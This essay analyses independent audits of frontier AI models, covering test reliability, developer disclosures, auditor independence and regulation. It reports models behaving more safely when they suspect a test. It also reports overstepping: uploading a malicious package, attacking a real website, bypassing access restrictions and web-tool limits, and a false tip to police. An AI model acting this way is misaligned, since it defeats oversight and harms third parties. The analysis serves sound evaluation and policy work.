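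In February 2026 Anthropic published evidence that recognising a test had changed a model's behaviour. According to the Indian news and brokerage site Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested or trained, and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. Anthropic called this a "moderate effect" and did not think it was hiding important problems, because the company had also examined the model's internal workings and watched its behaviour in pilot deployments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

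Even a moderate effect could noticeably distort a result. If a model misbehaved in 4% of real situations but in only 1% of the tests it recognised, and it recognised half the tests and treated the rest as real, testers would measure a rate of 2.5%. Outsiders using similar tests would get the same wrong answer, which would seem to confirm the developer's result.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes hacking evaluations in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A model may behave worse in a supposed simulation than it would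 if it knew real people could be hurt, so evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. The same outside partner built all the evaluations involved, so outsiders can also make serious mistakes in running tests.

Evaluation awareness therefore makes a simple outside test less useful for a frontier model than for X-ray software, and makes access to records of the model's real use more valuable.

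### What a pass is worth

These weaknesses can make a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a test passes 95% of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. If the test misses 10% of dangerous models, 20 of the other 200 would also pass. A model that passes would then have a 20 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.6%. If the test misses 40% of dangerous models, the chance rises to 80 in 840, or about 9.5%.

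In general, with a prior risk p, a miss rate m and a pass rate s for safe models, the risk that remains after a pass is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)s).

| Risk before the test | After a pass, if the test misses 10% | If it misses 40% | If it misses 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 30% | 50% |

If a test passes 95% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, a pass is no evidence that a model is safe. The pass rate for safe models matters much less than the rate for dangerous ones. Lowering the safe models' rate from 95% to 80% would raise the chance that a model that passes is dangerous only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

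The discount therefore depends mainly on the miss rate, which can't be estimated from the older systems. The chest X-ray products in Sheffield missed between 22% and 79% of visible lung cancers, but those figures measure how often software overlooks a tumour, not how often a test overlooks a dangerous AI model.

Testers could estimate the miss rate by training models to hide an ability or a harmful goal, then counting how many the test catches. If it caught 29 out of 29 such models, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 10% of models of that kind. Anthropic's August report similarly draws on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". As with artificial defects in pipelines, a fault built on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

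By the same arithmetic, if an outsider runs a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, passing both reduces the risk from 2.6% to about 0.3%. But if half of the 10% of dangerous models that get past the first test do so because they recognise tests, and would pass any similar one, the risk after two passes is about 1.4%. A second similar test would still be worth running, though it would be less useful than a different kind of evidence.

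The risk that remains after a reported pass also depends on the developer's honesty. If there were a 10% chance that a developer would report a pass for a model that had failed, that risk would be about 4.7% instead of 2.6%. An auditor who could confirm that the developer reported truthfully would remove the extra risk, but would not improve a test that misses too much.

### What developers know and what they publish

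A developer usually knows more than outsiders about how it built a model and what the model has done inside the company. It can use this knowledge to measure risks better or to choose what the public hears.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but did not show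 how close that estimate was to two. METR could not have pointed this out without access to the private version.

Developers also have an advantage in timing because they can test every version of a model, whereas an outsider who tests occasionally will often be describing an old one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on July 15 and appeared on November 5, 16 weeks later. Hospitals have a similar problem with software updates, but frontier models can change substantially in that time.

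Developers do sometimes publish findings against their own interest. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
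- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

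An outsider testing the public version of Claude would not have discovered these incidents, so Anthropic's disclosure of them is evidence that it is willing to report bad news. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic reports everything. The company had already notified the agencies and briefed the White House, so the incidents might have become public anyway. It also withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request, so outsiders can't fully check its account.

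Even a developer that is willing to disclose problems can disclose only those it notices. In the August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post about that report, the company also disclosed a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The disclosure is reassuring, but the company's safeguards were weaker than it believed during that time.

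### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to give auditors much of the access that developers have. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

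| Level | How the auditors work | What an outsider can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has the stated properties, provided the company's information is sound | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly | The company's overall risk is as described, with fewer facts taken on trust | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
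| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures | The same, with more confidence, but still without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, using methods that withstand attempts to deceive them | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | No |

At AAL-1, then, a reader still has to assume that the company has been honest about most of what the auditors did not see. That is a large assumption when the audit is meant to check the company's claims, although deceiving an auditor is riskier than leaving an unfavorable result out of a press release.

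The proposal borrows from other industries, where companies routinely show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers, security testers and product laboratories under strict terms. Secrecy alone therefore does not make an audit impossible. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that people moving between AI companies and audit firms wait before starting, and that auditors choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under such a rule, the hospital in Cleveland would have known that evidence on its old calcium-scoring software did not cover the new version.

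In many industries, independent scrutiny began only after a disaster, as with the American pipeline standard that followed the spill in Maryland. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs more foresight, because the first disaster could be too large to learn from safely. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to question how much auditing the proposal recommends, but it does not affect the observation that outsiders currently see too little.

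The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors a narrower role, with three functions. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In the third case, they may not be checking the developer's claims. "Outside experts tested our model" could refer to any of the three, so a reader needs to know which.

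The Forum usefully suggests repeating results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, and considers limited checks sufficient for models far below a threshold. But in its account, the developer decides when to involve assessors and how deeply. A developer that underestimates its model's abilities could therefore order a limited check when a thorough one is needed.

### Cost, secrecy, independence and capacity

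The cost of an audit rises with the level of assurance, and repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each announced plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year. A small developer could not afford to spend that much, but it might not need to if the depth of an audit depended on the risk.

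Secrecy is a harder problem. METR could publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing the evidence could itself have increased the risk. But the public then has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site, or using AI to summarise it. Neither would let readers check the evidence themselves, though a regulator could receive the full report.

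The auditor may also depend on the company. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai warns that an assessor may be judging safeguards it helped to design, or may accept a task so narrow that customers mistake its limited finding for general approval. Both problems are real, although Schellman would benefit from the accreditation rules Desai favours.

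Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that there is no settled way to fund the work. Accenture, one of its evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some interest in customers believing the models are safe. In at least one case, METR tested a Claude model under an unpaid agreement, but charity is unlikely to fund frequent audits of every leading developer.

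Few organisations have the skills to evaluate AI models for safety. If METR does most of the outside reviews, a blind spot in its methods could affect the whole industry. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Hiring more evaluators quickly would spread the work but could lower its quality, since a good financial or security auditor may know little about how a model can hide an ability.

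### What outsiders do in practice

In October 2025 Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether its models might act against human interests on their own initiative. The report puts the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released an internal review and a review by METR alongside it. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

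METR's terms still vary greatly, even with the same developer. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of the August report. METR's study of research speed went much deeper.

| Review of Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
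|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment (October 2026) | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Research speed (November 2026) | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

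The right to veto a review matters even when the developer does not use it. If Anthropic had blocked a review, readers might never have known it existed, just as they rarely learn which X-ray vendors declined a test. The terms of the November study were better in this respect because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

In November, after a deeper review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had relied only on Anthropic's own report might therefore have been wrong about how soon the danger could increase.

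### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The summary must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the law does not require developers to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

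Publishing a framework commits a company to little if the wording is loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. With wording like that, it would be hard for an auditor to show that a company had broken its commitments. Several developers also measured their risks relative to competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

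The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the riskiest models promise outside evaluations in addition to their own. They can skip the outside evaluations if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply fairly often.

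Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Desai objects that the accord does not define who counts as an independent assessor, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

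### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed safety standards. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and for evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team that access in October.

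*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and talk to the staff who built it. That would help with two of the problems above, weak elicitation and models that change before an outsider's report appears. But evaluators who work alongside a company's employees every day may come to share their assumptions.

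In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good objection to voluntary promises but a weaker one to the November plan, which would legally require Anthropic, too, to accept outside scrutiny.

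In the September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). An expensive audit would burden a small competitor more than Anthropic. Legislators could reduce Anthropic's advantage by requiring the deepest audits only for the most capable models, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-2.
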